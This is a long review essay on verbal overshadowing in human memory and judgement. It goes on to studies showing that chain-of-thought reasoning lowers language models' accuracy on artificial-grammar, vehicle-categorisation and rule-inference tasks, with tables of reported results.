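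The experiments with line-ups gave similar results. Describing the robber immediately made no significant difference to recognition, while describing the robber after a delay lowered correct identifications from 62% to 38% and made people worse at telling the robber from the others. This comparison is less controlled because the immediate version used students and the delayed one used mostly online volunteers, whereas both single-photograph experiments used students at the same university.

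Witnesses who identified a suspect from a line-up with high confidence were still reliable after giving a delayed description. They were right about 91% of the time, compared with 95% without one, and the difference was not significant.

### Do the words themselves interfere?

Some of the best evidence for the content account comes from people who perceive more than they can describe. Melcher and Schooler asked people to taste a wine and later pick it out from several others. Describing the wine lowered accuracy only for regular drinkers without training, who could taste differences they had no words for. It made no difference for trained experts or people who never drank wine.

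Those groups may have differed in other ways, so in a later study the researchers assigned people to different kinds of training in recognising mushrooms. Describing a mushroom harmed recognition in people who had practised telling mushrooms apart by eye, but tended to help those who had learned concepts for describing them.

Guessing also seems to increase the harm. Meissner, Brigham and Kelley found the strongest verbal overshadowing when participants had to fill 25 lines with a description, even if they felt they were guessing. Finger and Pezdek found that a long interview led people to give more incorrect details, and that those who gave more incorrect details were worse at recognising the face.

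Wilson and colleagues attributed the effect of timing to the content of the descriptions. They counted words that distinguished the robber from the other men in the line-up, such as "wavy" for his hair, and words that applied to all of them, such as "white" and "male". People who wrote straight after the film used more distinguishing words. Those who wrote 20 minutes later had probably forgotten some details, so their descriptions fitted the other men almost as well.

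The researchers then gave the descriptions to people who hadn't seen the film and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. These people chose correctly 14% of the time with an immediate description (about 9 of 63) and 3% of the time with a delayed one (about 2 of 65). The difference was significant, but it is based on very few correct choices. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time, so even the immediate descriptions hardly helped.

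The content account has two main weaknesses. Many studies have found that people who write better descriptions don't recognise the face any better. Describing one face can also harm memory for another. In one experiment, participants saw a man's face and a woman's face, and describing either one made them worse at recognising both. In another, participants saw 13 faces and described only the last, yet they also became worse at recognising the first 12, for which there was no description to interfere with memory.

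Describing something also doesn't seem to erase the visual memory of it. *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, by Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, explains that Schooler and Engstler-Schooler suspected people recall the accurate visual memory first and the misleading verbal one afterwards. They therefore gave participants little time to answer, and the harm decreased. This fits an account in which the words compete with an intact visual memory.

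### Does describing change how people look?

Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*, argued that the research largely supported the processing account. Part of his evidence was that describing one thing could impair people's recognition of others they had not described. The processing account explains this easily, because someone who has started to look at faces feature by feature will do so with every face.

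If the account is correct, other tasks that draw attention to details should cause the same harm. Macrae and Lewis tested this in *Do I Know You?* by showing people the robbery film and then showing them large letters made up of smaller ones, such as a big S built from little Js. Nobody described the robber. People who had to report the small letters were worse at recognising him than a control group, and people who had to report the large letters were better.

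The processing account also explains why the effect is easy to weaken or remove. Finger and Pezdek found that it was weaker when there was a long pause between the description and the test. In a later experiment, Finger removed it by having people listen to music or work through a maze. These activities may have returned people to their usual way of looking at faces, but it is less clear why they would remove wrong details from memory.

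Chin and Schooler reviewed the field in 2008 and found surprisingly little direct evidence of the change in processing itself. They proposed testing whether people who had just described a face would notice the small letters in the letter task more readily. Experiments on mental imagery are also hard to explain with this account. People who name a picture while first looking at it are later worse at rotating it in their minds to find a hidden shape. They used words from the start, so their way of thinking didn't change between seeing the picture and using the memory.

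The delay experiments suggest a way to separate the content and processing accounts. Witnesses could describe the robber 20 minutes after the film and then wait another 20 minutes before the line-up. Much of the loss in accuracy should remain if it comes from a vague description, but most of it should disappear if it comes from a temporary way of looking at faces. This test would not be decisive, because people might also rely less on an old description than on a fresh one.

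Chin and Schooler think that different mechanisms operate in different situations. That seems the best reading of the evidence, since none of the three accounts explains all of it. Caution alone can't explain the lower d′ after a delayed description, and interference from the words can't easily explain worse recognition of faces that nobody described.

### When describing does no harm

Researchers have reported verbal overshadowing for colours, music, voices and abstract figures as well as faces. According to Liu and colleagues, the effect doesn't extend to things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement.

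*Dissociating positive and negative influences of verbal processing* reports four experiments with pictures of faces and objects. Describing the pictures aloud after studying them made people worse at recognising both kinds, but only when the pictures were unfamiliar. Speaking aloud while studying the pictures made people better at recognising objects but not faces.

Weatherford, Meltzer and colleagues (2020), in *Never forget a face*, found that describing a face can even improve recognition. They argue that describing a face helps people recall several aspects of the occasion when they saw it. The three experiments in *When do words hurt?* also found that changing the demands of the memory test could weaken the harm or turn it into a benefit.

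The joint replication is therefore strong evidence about only one film, one robber and one kind of test. Zwaan recommended further coordinated experiments with other materials and tasks to see how far the effect extends.

### Learning an artificial grammar

People can learn patterns without being able to describe them, which psychologists call implicit learning. They often study it with an artificial grammar, a small set of invented rules that generates strings of letters.

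A simple grammar might require every string to start with T, continue with any number of Ss, and end with XV. It would produce TXV, TSXV and TSSXV but not TSVX. Real experiments use more complicated grammars with several branches and loops. Participants study strings from the grammar and then judge whether new strings fit it. They can often tell which are correct without being able to explain how.

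Reber reported in 1976 that telling people to look for the rules made them worse at learning an artificial grammar from strings of letters. Fallshore and Schooler (1993) found that people who had to put their knowledge of such a grammar into words also did worse than people who didn't. One plausible explanation is that people know many small facts about which letters tend to go together, but the rules they can state are incomplete or wrong. People who rely on those rules then ignore some of what they have learned.

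Liu and colleagues report, however, that only some studies have found that telling people to search for rules makes their judgements of the strings worse. How often this happens is therefore uncertain. There is stronger evidence that people can judge the strings without being able to explain their judgements.

Reber's instructions also acted at a different stage from the descriptions in the face experiments. People told to look for rules do so while they are still learning, so they may never acquire some of the knowledge that others pick up. A witness who describes the robber has already formed a memory of him, and the description may interfere with using it. Poor performance after rule search is therefore not by itself evidence of verbal overshadowing.

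### Explaining a pattern that has exceptions

Asking people to explain why something belongs to a category often helps them learn. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which explaining led people to discover broad, simple patterns. Explaining becomes a disadvantage when the pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) found that people asked to explain categories with exceptions learned more slowly and made more errors.

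Suppose, for example, that a learner repeatedly sorts the same ten vehicles into two groups. Colour gives the right answer for eight of them and the wrong answer for the other two. A learner who explains each answer will probably notice the colour rule quickly and reach 80% accuracy, but will keep making the same two mistakes as long as they trust the rule. A learner who memorises each vehicle separately will start more slowly but can reach 100%.

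The example also suggests that explaining would help the same learner classify a hundred new vehicles, because the colour rule would be right most of the time, while a memory of the original ten would be of little use. Whether explaining does harm depends on whether the task requires knowing the general pattern or remembering individual cases.

The effect is plausible and fits the evidence that explaining draws people's attention to general patterns. No one has run a test of it comparable to the 31-laboratory replication on faces, so its usual size is uncertain.

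### Thinking aloud while solving problems

Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) asked people to think aloud while they solved two types of problem. Analytic problems can be solved by step-by-step reasoning, while insight problems can't and often require people to drop an assumption they hadn't noticed making. A familiar insight problem is to join nine dots in a square grid with four straight lines without lifting the pen, which is possible only if the lines extend beyond the square.

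Thinking aloud made people worse at the insight problems but not at the analytic ones. This makes a general explanation, such as distraction from speaking, less likely, because a general effect should have harmed both. Talking could still interfere more with insight problems for some other reason. According to the processing account, putting thoughts into words favours careful work on details, which suits analytic problems but makes it harder to see a problem in a new way.

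The effect may also depend on who is thinking aloud. In a 2002 study by Kim, thinking aloud harmed East Asian Americans' performance on reasoning problems but not European Americans'. Chin and Schooler interpret this as support for the processing account, because other research suggests that East Asians rely more on seeing things as a whole. This is possible, but the study compared existing groups that may differ in many other ways, including how used they are to thinking aloud.

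People may also judge less well when they give reasons. In 1991 Wilson and Schooler had people taste strawberry jams. Those who listed and analysed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who only rated the jams. This shows worse judgement only if the experts' ratings are the right standard, and a right answer is harder to establish for taste in jam than for the identity of a bank robber.

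Sieck, Quinn and Schooler used a task with clearer standards, asking people to judge how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs had the same underlying structure, while others shared only superficial details such as names and places. People who gave reasons for their judgements were worse at distinguishing the two kinds of pairs.

### Does deliberation lead to worse choices?

Dijksterhuis reported in 2004 that people sometimes make poor choices when they deliberate about options with many features. The underlying idea, known as the deliberation-without-attention hypothesis, is that people who face a difficult choice will decide better after a period of distraction than after an equally long period of conscious thought (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012, *The unconscious thought advantage*).

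In a typical experiment, participants read about several cars or apartments, each with many good and bad features. The researchers design the options so that one is clearly the best. Some participants then think about their choice for a few minutes while others do an unrelated task, and the researchers compare how many in each group choose the best option.

Unlike in the face experiments, participants in this design don't have to describe anything. It compares thinking about the options with being busy with something else. Even if distraction did lead to better choices, this would not show that putting thoughts into words caused the harm. People might choose badly because they can't keep so many features in mind at once.

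The evidence for an advantage of distraction weakened as more researchers tested it. Acker, in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, repeated a 2006 experiment by Dijksterhuis and colleagues with 98 Australian students and did not reproduce the advantage. He then combined 17 experiments and found little evidence for it overall, though he thought it might exist under particular conditions. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn looked for those conditions in a series of experiments, starting from factors identified in an earlier meta-analysis, and reported further failures to replicate.

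Some researchers suggested that doctors, too, might make better diagnoses after a period of distraction. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) reports that published attempts to demonstrate this have been inconsistent.

In *On making the right choice* (2015), Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues combined a large replication with a meta-analysis of the earlier experiments and considered publication bias in those experiments' results. They concluded that there is "no reliable support" for the claim that a brief distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation.

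## Artificial grammars and categories with exceptions

Liu and colleagues turned two of these human experiments into text-only tests for language models. In the first, a model is given strings of letters that follow hidden rules and judges whether a new string follows them too. In the second, it learns by trial and error to sort ten vehicles into two classes, and the most obvious rule misclassifies about two of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did much worse on both tests when it wrote out its reasoning.

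People may lose accuracy partly because the knowledge involved is hard to put into words. For models, the evidence suggests that ordinary mistakes are a more likely cause, with the model misreading the examples or settling on the wrong feature in its written reasoning. A better instruction removed the loss on the vehicle task, and GPT-5 solved a related grammar task almost perfectly once it was told what kind of rule to look for.

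### A small grammar

A finite-state grammar consists of points, called nodes, and one-way arrows between them. Each arrow carries a letter, and any route from the start to the end spells a legal string. This one has four nodes:

| Arrow | Letter |
|---|---|
| Start → A | T |
| Start → B | P |
| A → A | S |
| A → B | X |
| B → A | V |
| B → End | K |

The shortest legal string is PK, which goes from the start to B and then to the end. Going through A first gives TXK, and repeating the loop at A gives TSXK and TSSXK. The arrow from B back to A allows strings such as PVXK and TXVSXK.

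Replacing one letter of a legal string usually makes it illegal. For example, PVSXK is legal but PTSXK is not, because P leads to B and no arrow from B is labeled T.

Someone who has never seen the arrows can still catch the mistake by counting pairs of neighbouring letters. Suppose the training strings are PK, TXK, TSXK, TSSXK, PVXK and TXVSXK. These are the number of times that each pair in the two new strings occurs in them:

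| New string | Pair counts in the training strings |
|---|---|
| PVSXK (legal) | PV 1, VS 1, SX 3, XK 5 |
| PTSXK (illegal) | PT 0, TS 2, SX 3, XK 5 |

The counts add up to 10 for both strings, so the illegal one looks just as familiar overall. It stands out because the pair PT never occurs. SXK is also illegal, even though it contains only familiar pairs, because no legal string starts with S.

In this grammar each letter appears on only one arrow, so the pairs and the first and last letters are enough to classify every string. Liu and colleagues assigned letters at random, so one letter could appear on several arrows. An illegal string can then consist entirely of familiar pairs, and a small set of training strings may leave out some legal pairs. Counting pairs therefore helps with their grammars but doesn't classify every string correctly.

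### The experiment with 100 grammars

Liu and colleagues generated 100 random grammars with six nodes each, including the start and end nodes. From each grammar they sampled 37 legal strings of up to eight letters, using 15 as training examples and 22 as test questions. They also made 22 illegal test strings by replacing one letter of a legal string with another letter from the same grammar. This gave 44 questions per grammar and 4,400 in total. The correct answer was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half.

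The direct prompt told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", while the chain-of-thought prompt asked it to reason first. These are the results for the eight models that answered all the questions both ways, all of them from 2024:

| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | CoT effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
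| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | −2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |

With chain of thought, every model scored between 51% and 68%. GPT-4o lost the most, largely because its direct answers were almost 17 points more accurate than any other model's. The losses of about 2 points are less certain, partly because the 44 questions about one grammar are not independent.

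Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose slightly with chain-of-thought. The reported p-value of 0.969 is consistent with a one-sided test for a loss. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, so the gain is uncertain.

The paper's abstract reports a larger drop, of 36.3 points, between two different models. On 440 of the questions, GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 57.7%. Liu and colleagues couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so its accuracy without reasoning is unknown. If its direct answers had been about as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, at 66%, reasoning would have lowered its accuracy by only about 8 points.

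Comparing GPT-4o's own scores with and without chain of thought is better, because it rules out differences between models as the cause. In a separate check on what appear to be the same 440 questions from ten grammars, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly and 62.5% with chain of thought. This loss of 31.5 points is still larger than its loss on the full set, because its direct answers were unusually accurate on this subset.

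### Changing the grammar and the prompt

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with simpler grammars, which they made by merging nodes:

| Nodes in the grammar | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.6% | 76.6% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Reasoning did not lower accuracy on grammars with three nodes, which have only one node between the start and the end and a rule short enough to state. Complexity alone doesn't explain the other results, because accuracy fell more with four nodes than with five.

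GPT-4o's loss in accuracy also hardly changed when the researchers made its sampling more random. With tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes several lines of reasoning and votes on the best, it scored 64.5%, compared with 62.5% for ordinary chain of thought. The difference is about nine questions out of 440, which could easily be chance.

In another test, the prompt told GPT-4o to look for pairs of letters, and it scored 68.4%. The paper compares this with GPT-4o's scores on all 4,400 questions, although the test used only the smaller subset that o1-preview had answered. On that subset, GPT-4o scored 94.0% without chain-of-thought and 62.5% with it, so the instruction recovered about 6 points of a loss of more than 31. Evidently, GPT-4o could not reliably carry out a good method in writing even when the prompt supplied it.

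### A chain that gets the facts wrong

In one published example, GPT-4o rejected the legal string DGBDQC for having six letters, reasoning incorrectly that all the training strings had seven. Nine of the 15 training strings had five or six. The model also left B out of its list of letters that could appear in third place, then accepted the B in third place in DGBDQC.

Counting pairs gives the right answer here. The training strings contain DG six times, GB, BD and DQ twice each, and QC once, so every pair in the new string is familiar. GPT-4o's explicit rule was false, and checking it against the examples would have shown this.

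The same kind of mistake can happen when the model doesn't have to discover any rules. *RELIC* (2025) gives models a complete grammar and asks whether that grammar can produce a particular string. In one example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, sensibly planned to work through the grammar's rules. It then started counting tokens, which was irrelevant, and after further mistakes wrongly rejected the string. One example can't show how common this is, but the difficulty here can't have been that the rules were impossible to put into words.

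### Newer models on related grammar tasks

The closest test of newer models uses a different task. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) generated random three-state automata in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*. Each automaton reads letters one at a time, changes state according to fixed rules, and outputs a 0 or a 1 after each letter.

For example, an automaton might output 1 whenever it has read an even number of a's. The letters a, b, a, c, a would then produce 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and another a would produce 1. In the experiment, models saw 30 letters with the first 29 outputs and had to predict the last one. The final column below shows what happened when the prompt also explained that the outputs came from a three-state automaton:

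| Model | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt | Reasoning prompt with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79.8% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 74.2% | 76.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.8% | 74.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 83.6% | 96.7% |

The three models without built-in reasoning lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy when they reasoned. With reasoning, GPT-4o did no better than always predicting an automaton's more common output, which would score 68.9% without using the letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost 13 points here, although it had not lost accuracy on the grammars of Liu and colleagues.

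The two reasoning models, o3-mini and GPT-5, each scored about the same with the first two prompts. This is weak evidence that reasoning no longer lowers accuracy, because both models may have reasoned under the direct prompt too.

The last column shows that GPT-5 gained 13 points when it was told what kind of rule to look for, and did about as well as an exhaustive search through every possible automaton, which scored 96.4%. So its reasoning could handle the problem, but without the hint it didn't find the right kind of rule. GPT-4o gained nothing from the same hint.

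Results were less consistent on a second task, in which models had to complete a string so that the automaton would accept it. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 72.4% to 60.0% but had no clear effect on GPT-4o or GPT-5. GPT-5, the newest model tested, dates from August 2025, so these tests don't show how 2026 models would do.

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) compared GPT-4o with o3-mini on grammar tasks adapted from human experiments. In one task, each model judged 120 strings from a finite-state grammar and was told after each judgment whether it was correct. Both models improved with practice and did better on the simpler of two grammars, as people do. GPT-4o was more accurate overall, although the evidence for the difference was only moderate.

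In another task, certain marker words had to come before certain other words. After seeing 24 correct sentences, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence, including the correct ones, while GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct ones. Some of o3-mini's explanations mention treating any departure from the examples as an error. The two models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the cause of this gap.

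### Learning ten vehicles

In the vehicle task, each vehicle has a licence plate, a descriptor such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris", and three irrelevant features: its transmission, seat covers and number of doors. The descriptor suggests either a cold or a warm climate, which predicts the vehicle's class about 80% of the time. Each licence plate is unique, so it always identifies the right class for a vehicle the model has seen before.

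The model classifies the vehicles one at a time and learns after each whether it was right. It then goes through the same ten again in a new order, with all the earlier questions, answers and corrections still in its prompt. The test ends when it gets all ten right in one pass, or after 15 passes. Liu and colleagues used 240 lists of vehicles and report the average number of passes that each model needed:

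| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

A perfect memoriser would normally need two passes, one to learn the answers and another to repeat them. GPT-4o came close to this when it answered directly. With chain of thought, it often failed to learn the whole list within 15 passes, so the figure of 12.5 passes probably understates how many it would have needed.

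With chain of thought, GPT-4o improved at first but then stalled at about eight correct answers out of ten, the score it would get by always following the climate rule and missing the two exceptions. It reached ten out of ten by the second or third pass when it answered directly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning led the model to rely on the general rule rather than the answers already in its prompt. The match with 80% supports this, but errors spread over all the vehicles could also produce an average of eight. Counting how many errors fell on the exceptions would test the explanation more directly.

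Chain of thought did better than direct answering on the first pass, when every vehicle was new and memory couldn't help, but did worse later in the same test.

### Telling the model what to look at

Liu and colleagues then told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plates, but this had a limited effect. With chain of thought, the model learned the full list in only 11 of 30 trials, compared with all 30 when it answered directly.

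A more specific instruction worked much better. When told to check whether it had already seen a vehicle with the same plate, the model succeeded with chain of thought in 14 of 15 trials, after an average of 3.6 passes. When the researchers combined the two instructions, both methods succeeded on the second pass in all 15 trials, so the loss disappeared. GPT-4o could use the plates in its written reasoning, but it needed to be told that they were the feature to use.

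In a further test, they replaced the plates with a "licence plate type" that was 0 for every vehicle in class A and 1 for every vehicle in class B. Direct answering needed 1.84 passes on average, but chain of thought did not succeed within the limit of seven passes in 29 of 30 trials.

This is a problem for the idea that reasoning does harm because the right answer can't be put into words. "Type 0 means class A" is simpler and more accurate than any rule about climate, so a model that looks for general rules should prefer it. GPT-4o seems instead to have concentrated on features that sounded meaningful. In the published example, it discusses the descriptor, transmission, seat covers and doors but never mentions the plate. It also speculates, irrelevantly, about whether class A means commercial vehicles. However, this was only the second vehicle on the first pass, when the plate couldn't yet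 have helped.

Ma and Xu report a broadly similar result on grammatical exceptions. They taught models nine invented nouns, some with the regular plural ending "-ka" and others with irregular endings, then asked for the plurals of new nouns. When five of the nine nouns were regular, o3-mini used "-ka" for new nouns 76% of the time and GPT-4o 42%. When only three were regular, the figures were 57% and 5%. o3-mini, the reasoning model, relied more on the general pattern, and its choices were closer to those of human adults. A new noun has no single correct plural, so this difference doesn't count as a gain or loss in accuracy.

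### Implicit learning or surface matching?

Models that do well on the vehicle task when they answer directly might do so by finding the last time the same licence plate appeared and copying the answer that followed. This requires no knowledge of a category, so their success is poor evidence of implicit learning like that of humans.

Copying is harder in the grammar task because the test strings are new. Overall similarity doesn't help much either, since an illegal string differs from a legal one by a single letter. A model could still do well by matching short fragments of the test strings against the examples.

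Gupta and colleagues tested how accurately such fragments can predict a sequence. They wrote a simple program that finds where the last three symbols appeared earlier in the sequence and predicts whatever usually followed them. It scored 91.1% on the task of predicting an automaton's output, better than any language model that was not given an explanation of the task. Most of the models without built-in reasoning scored between 87% and 91% when they answered directly, about the same as a program using two or three symbols would. These scores are consistent with fragment matching, but they don't prove that the models use it.

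Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can do more than this. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) finds that they learn some of these simple formal languages from examples better than older recurrent networks do. Gupta and colleagues cite this work as evidence that specially trained transformers can also beat programs that count fragments.

Even if models do match fragments, they may not differ from people in this respect. Ma and Xu list three theories of how people learn artificial grammars: by tracking statistics, remembering chunks, or extracting abstract rules. If people remember chunks, they too rely on familiar fragments.

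A better test would use illegal strings made entirely of familiar pairs and legal strings that contain a pair missing from the examples. A model that depends on pairs would get both kinds wrong, while one that had learned the grammar's longer structure could get them right.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea of implicit learning to social bias. Models may learn associations between words much as they learn which letters go together, so reasoning might also change their results on tests of implicit bias. The researchers report important limits to this account, and a change in measured bias is different from a loss of accuracy on a grammar.

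### Can models state the rules they use?

Ma and Xu asked models to explain their choices after each task to see whether the models could state the patterns they had learned. In the test with plurals, o3-mini correctly named "-ka" as the regular ending in 17 of 30 runs, while GPT-4o never did. In the test with marker words, GPT-4o could tell the markers from the other words but couldn't say which belonged together. Its judgements didn't reflect which belonged together either, so it probably hadn't learned that part of the pattern. A model's failure to state a rule is evidence of implicit knowledge only if its answers show that it has learned the rule.

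Older models struggled to state even very simple rules. In one small test in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 had to identify which word decided whether a text received the label "True". It succeeded on one of 20 problems (about 5%), and adding five examples of written reasoning to the prompt made no difference.

Reasoning may help newer models when the task is to describe a rule. *Large Linguistic Models* (2023), in a version that includes OpenAI's o1, found that o1 far outperformed other models on difficult tasks in explicit linguistic analysis. The researchers speculate that chain of thought is responsible, but o1 also differs from the other models in its training.

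*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measures how well one model can convey a concept to another. The first model follows an instruction to label texts, for example by whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second model sees the labelled texts and tries to write an instruction that would produce the same labels. The paper then compares the labels that the two instructions produce on new texts. This tests whether the second model's instruction works, which is more useful than checking whether it sounds right.

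The study covered about 1,200 concepts. Models could already convey those that depended on local patterns, such as how a joke sets up its punchline. Stronger models might eventually convey some that depend on the structure of a whole text. Concepts tied to social identity, such as a comedian's voice, seemed likely to remain difficult, and adding examples helped little. People's labels showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models struggled to convey, but this doesn't show that people could explain those concepts.

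The study doesn't cover letter strings or compare reasoning with direct answering. Its results still suggest that a strong model may be able to put a small artificial grammar into words, since much of such a grammar consists of local patterns. To test this with the same method, one model would write a rule from the 15 training strings, and a second would judge new strings using only that rule. If the second model matched the first one's direct answers, the rule could be put into words, and the accuracy loss would have to come from how models look for the rule or apply it.

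## Inferring a rule from examples

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets built around rules that fit in one line of code. Chain of thought lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. Because the rules are so short, the loss can't be due to their being hard to put into words.

Chain-of-thought seems to have lowered accuracy mainly because models from 2024 were poor at working out rules in writing. Their reasoning also put text between the examples and the answer, which probably lowered accuracy further. The result reflects the limits of those models more than the nature of the task, since reasoning models from 2026 get almost everything right on ARC, the best known of these puzzles.

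### A rule that fits in one line

In-context learning means inferring how to do a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In pattern-based in-context learning, a single rule f connects every input to its output. The prompt contains k demonstrations, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), with

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) for every i,

and the model has to produce f(x) for a new input x. With an artificial grammar, by contrast, a model only judges whether a string is legal, and the full rule may be hard to describe without a diagram.

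This is an item from List Function, one of the nine datasets:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 | 41, 0, 89 |
| 43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 | 22 |
| 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 | 53, 73 |
| 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93 | ? |

The rule is to keep everything after the first 0, so the answer is 53, 40, 93. The second and third examples also fit "keep everything after the last 0", but the first example has two zeros and rules that out.

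In ARC, MiniARC and 1D-ARC, grids or rows of coloured squares, written as numbers, change according to a hidden rule. The task in RAVEN is to find the missing entry in a pattern of symbols. In SCAN, MiniSCAN, COGS and SALT, it is to translate phrases or sentences into an invented or formal language.

Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, cite an estimate that 12% of ARC puzzles can't be described in natural language. That can't explain the overall drop in accuracy with chain-of-thought, because accuracy also fell on list functions, where the rule is a short piece of Python.

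### Direct answering did better on all nine datasets

The direct prompt asked for an answer without any explanation, and the chain-of-thought prompt asked for reasoning first. Both contained the same demonstrations, none of which showed any reasoning. The 16 models date from 2022 to early 2025, and none was a reasoning model. These are the averages, ordered by the length of the chains:

| Dataset | Direct answering | CoT effect | Average tokens with chain of thought |
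|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 62.8% | −2.8 | 135 |
| SALT | 37.7% | −3.6 | 176 |
| MiniSCAN | 20.9% | −3.7 | 240 |
| COGS | 19.7% | −4.9 | 244 |
| List Function | 44.6% | −5.8 | 305 |
| 1D-ARC | 41.3% | −6.4 | 360 |
| MiniARC | 17.1% | −6.8 | 420 |
| RAVEN | 17.3% | −9.9 | 435 |
| ARC | 10.0% | −2.5 | 914 |

Zheng and colleagues also express the 5.1-point difference as a 20.4% relative improvement for direct answering, which scored about 30% on average, compared with about 25% for chain of thought.

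Here, chain of thought scored lower in 126 of 142 pairings of a model with a test, compared with about a quarter of the pairings in the broad survey by Sprague and colleagues. In most of the exceptions the difference was small, and several came from weak models such as GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B.

With chain-of-thought reasoning, larger models lost about as many points of accuracy as smaller ones. Averaged over the nine datasets, Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.9 points and the 405B version lost 4.7. The 8B model was much less accurate when answering directly, so it lost nearly a third of its accuracy, compared with about a ninth for the 405B model.

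Two more elaborate ways of prompting a model to reason also scored below direct answering. ReAct, which has the model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, scored 8.0 points lower. A version of tree-of-thought prompting, which has the model imagine a discussion between three experts, scored 9.6 points lower. These figures are less reliable as measures of reasoning, because some of the failures look like formatting problems. For example, Mistral Small 3 solved 47.5% of the 901 problems in 1D-ARC when answering directly and none with ReAct.

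On COGS and List Function, the researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15, and the advantage of direct answering grew as they added more. This is surprising if models use their written reasoning to test possible rules, because each extra example is another chance to reject a wrong one. The result suggests that the models made better use of the extra examples when they answered directly.

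### Putting text between the examples and the answer

Contextual distance is the number of tokens between the demonstrations or instructions and the answer that depends on them. Chain of thought adds several hundred tokens of reasoning to this distance compared with direct answering, and the model might make less use of the examples as a result.

To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models write irrelevant text before answering. In one version, the models recited one, two, four or eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, at about 150 tokens each. In the other, they counted down to one from 50, 100, 200 or 400. The text was therefore 150 to 1,200 tokens long, compared with 150 to 500 for a typical chain of thought.

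Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer, except with the countdown on COGS, where models often output a refusal instead of the longer countdowns from 200 or 400.

The loss of accuracy after reciting a sonnet is reasonable evidence that distance does some harm, though part of the loss may come from switching between two unrelated tasks. In the original chain-of-thought experiments by Wei and colleagues, a row of dots before the answer made little difference, but the row was only as long as an equation.

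On MiniARC and COGS, models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. The distance between the examples and the answer can't explain this, so something in the reasoning itself must have made the answers worse.

In a second experiment, the researchers moved each model's reasoning to the start of the prompt, before the examples, and had the model answer directly. This kept the reasoning but put the examples next to the answer again. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary chain of thought, but still lower than when the model answered without any reasoning.

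The improvement may overstate the effect of distance. Some of the reasoning chains contained a final answer, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini remove it before they moved the chains. In ordinary chain of thought, a model that has written a wrong answer in its reasoning will probably repeat it. Moving the chain and deleting its answer both make that less likely, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would leave the chain where it is and repeat the demonstrations after it.

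The remaining gap to direct answering is easier to interpret because the examples were next to the answer and the wrong conclusions were gone. Having the reasoning in the prompt still lowered accuracy.

In the averages in the table above, the loss similarly grew with the length of the chains on eight of the nine datasets. ARC is the exception, but models answering directly solved only 10% of its puzzles, so they had little accuracy to lose. This pattern fits the contextual distance explanation, though it would also appear if harder rules led to both longer chains and more mistakes. A comparison within MiniARC points towards mistakes rather than length, because the prompt with three imaginary experts produced shorter text than ordinary chain of thought (233 tokens against 420) but a larger loss (8.3 points against 6.8).

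### Finding the rule and applying it

A model that reasons step by step has to find the rule and then apply it. Zheng and colleagues tested these stages separately with six models on List Function and MiniSCAN. To test inference, they showed each model the examples and asked it to state the rule. To test execution, they gave it the correct rule and a new input.

On List Function, the model had to write its rule as a Python function. The researchers tested each function against the correct outputs for all the available inputs. More than 95% of the functions ran, so broken code explains few of the failures. On MiniSCAN, the model wrote its rules in words, and another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged whether they were right. Its judgments matched those of human judges about 97% of the time.

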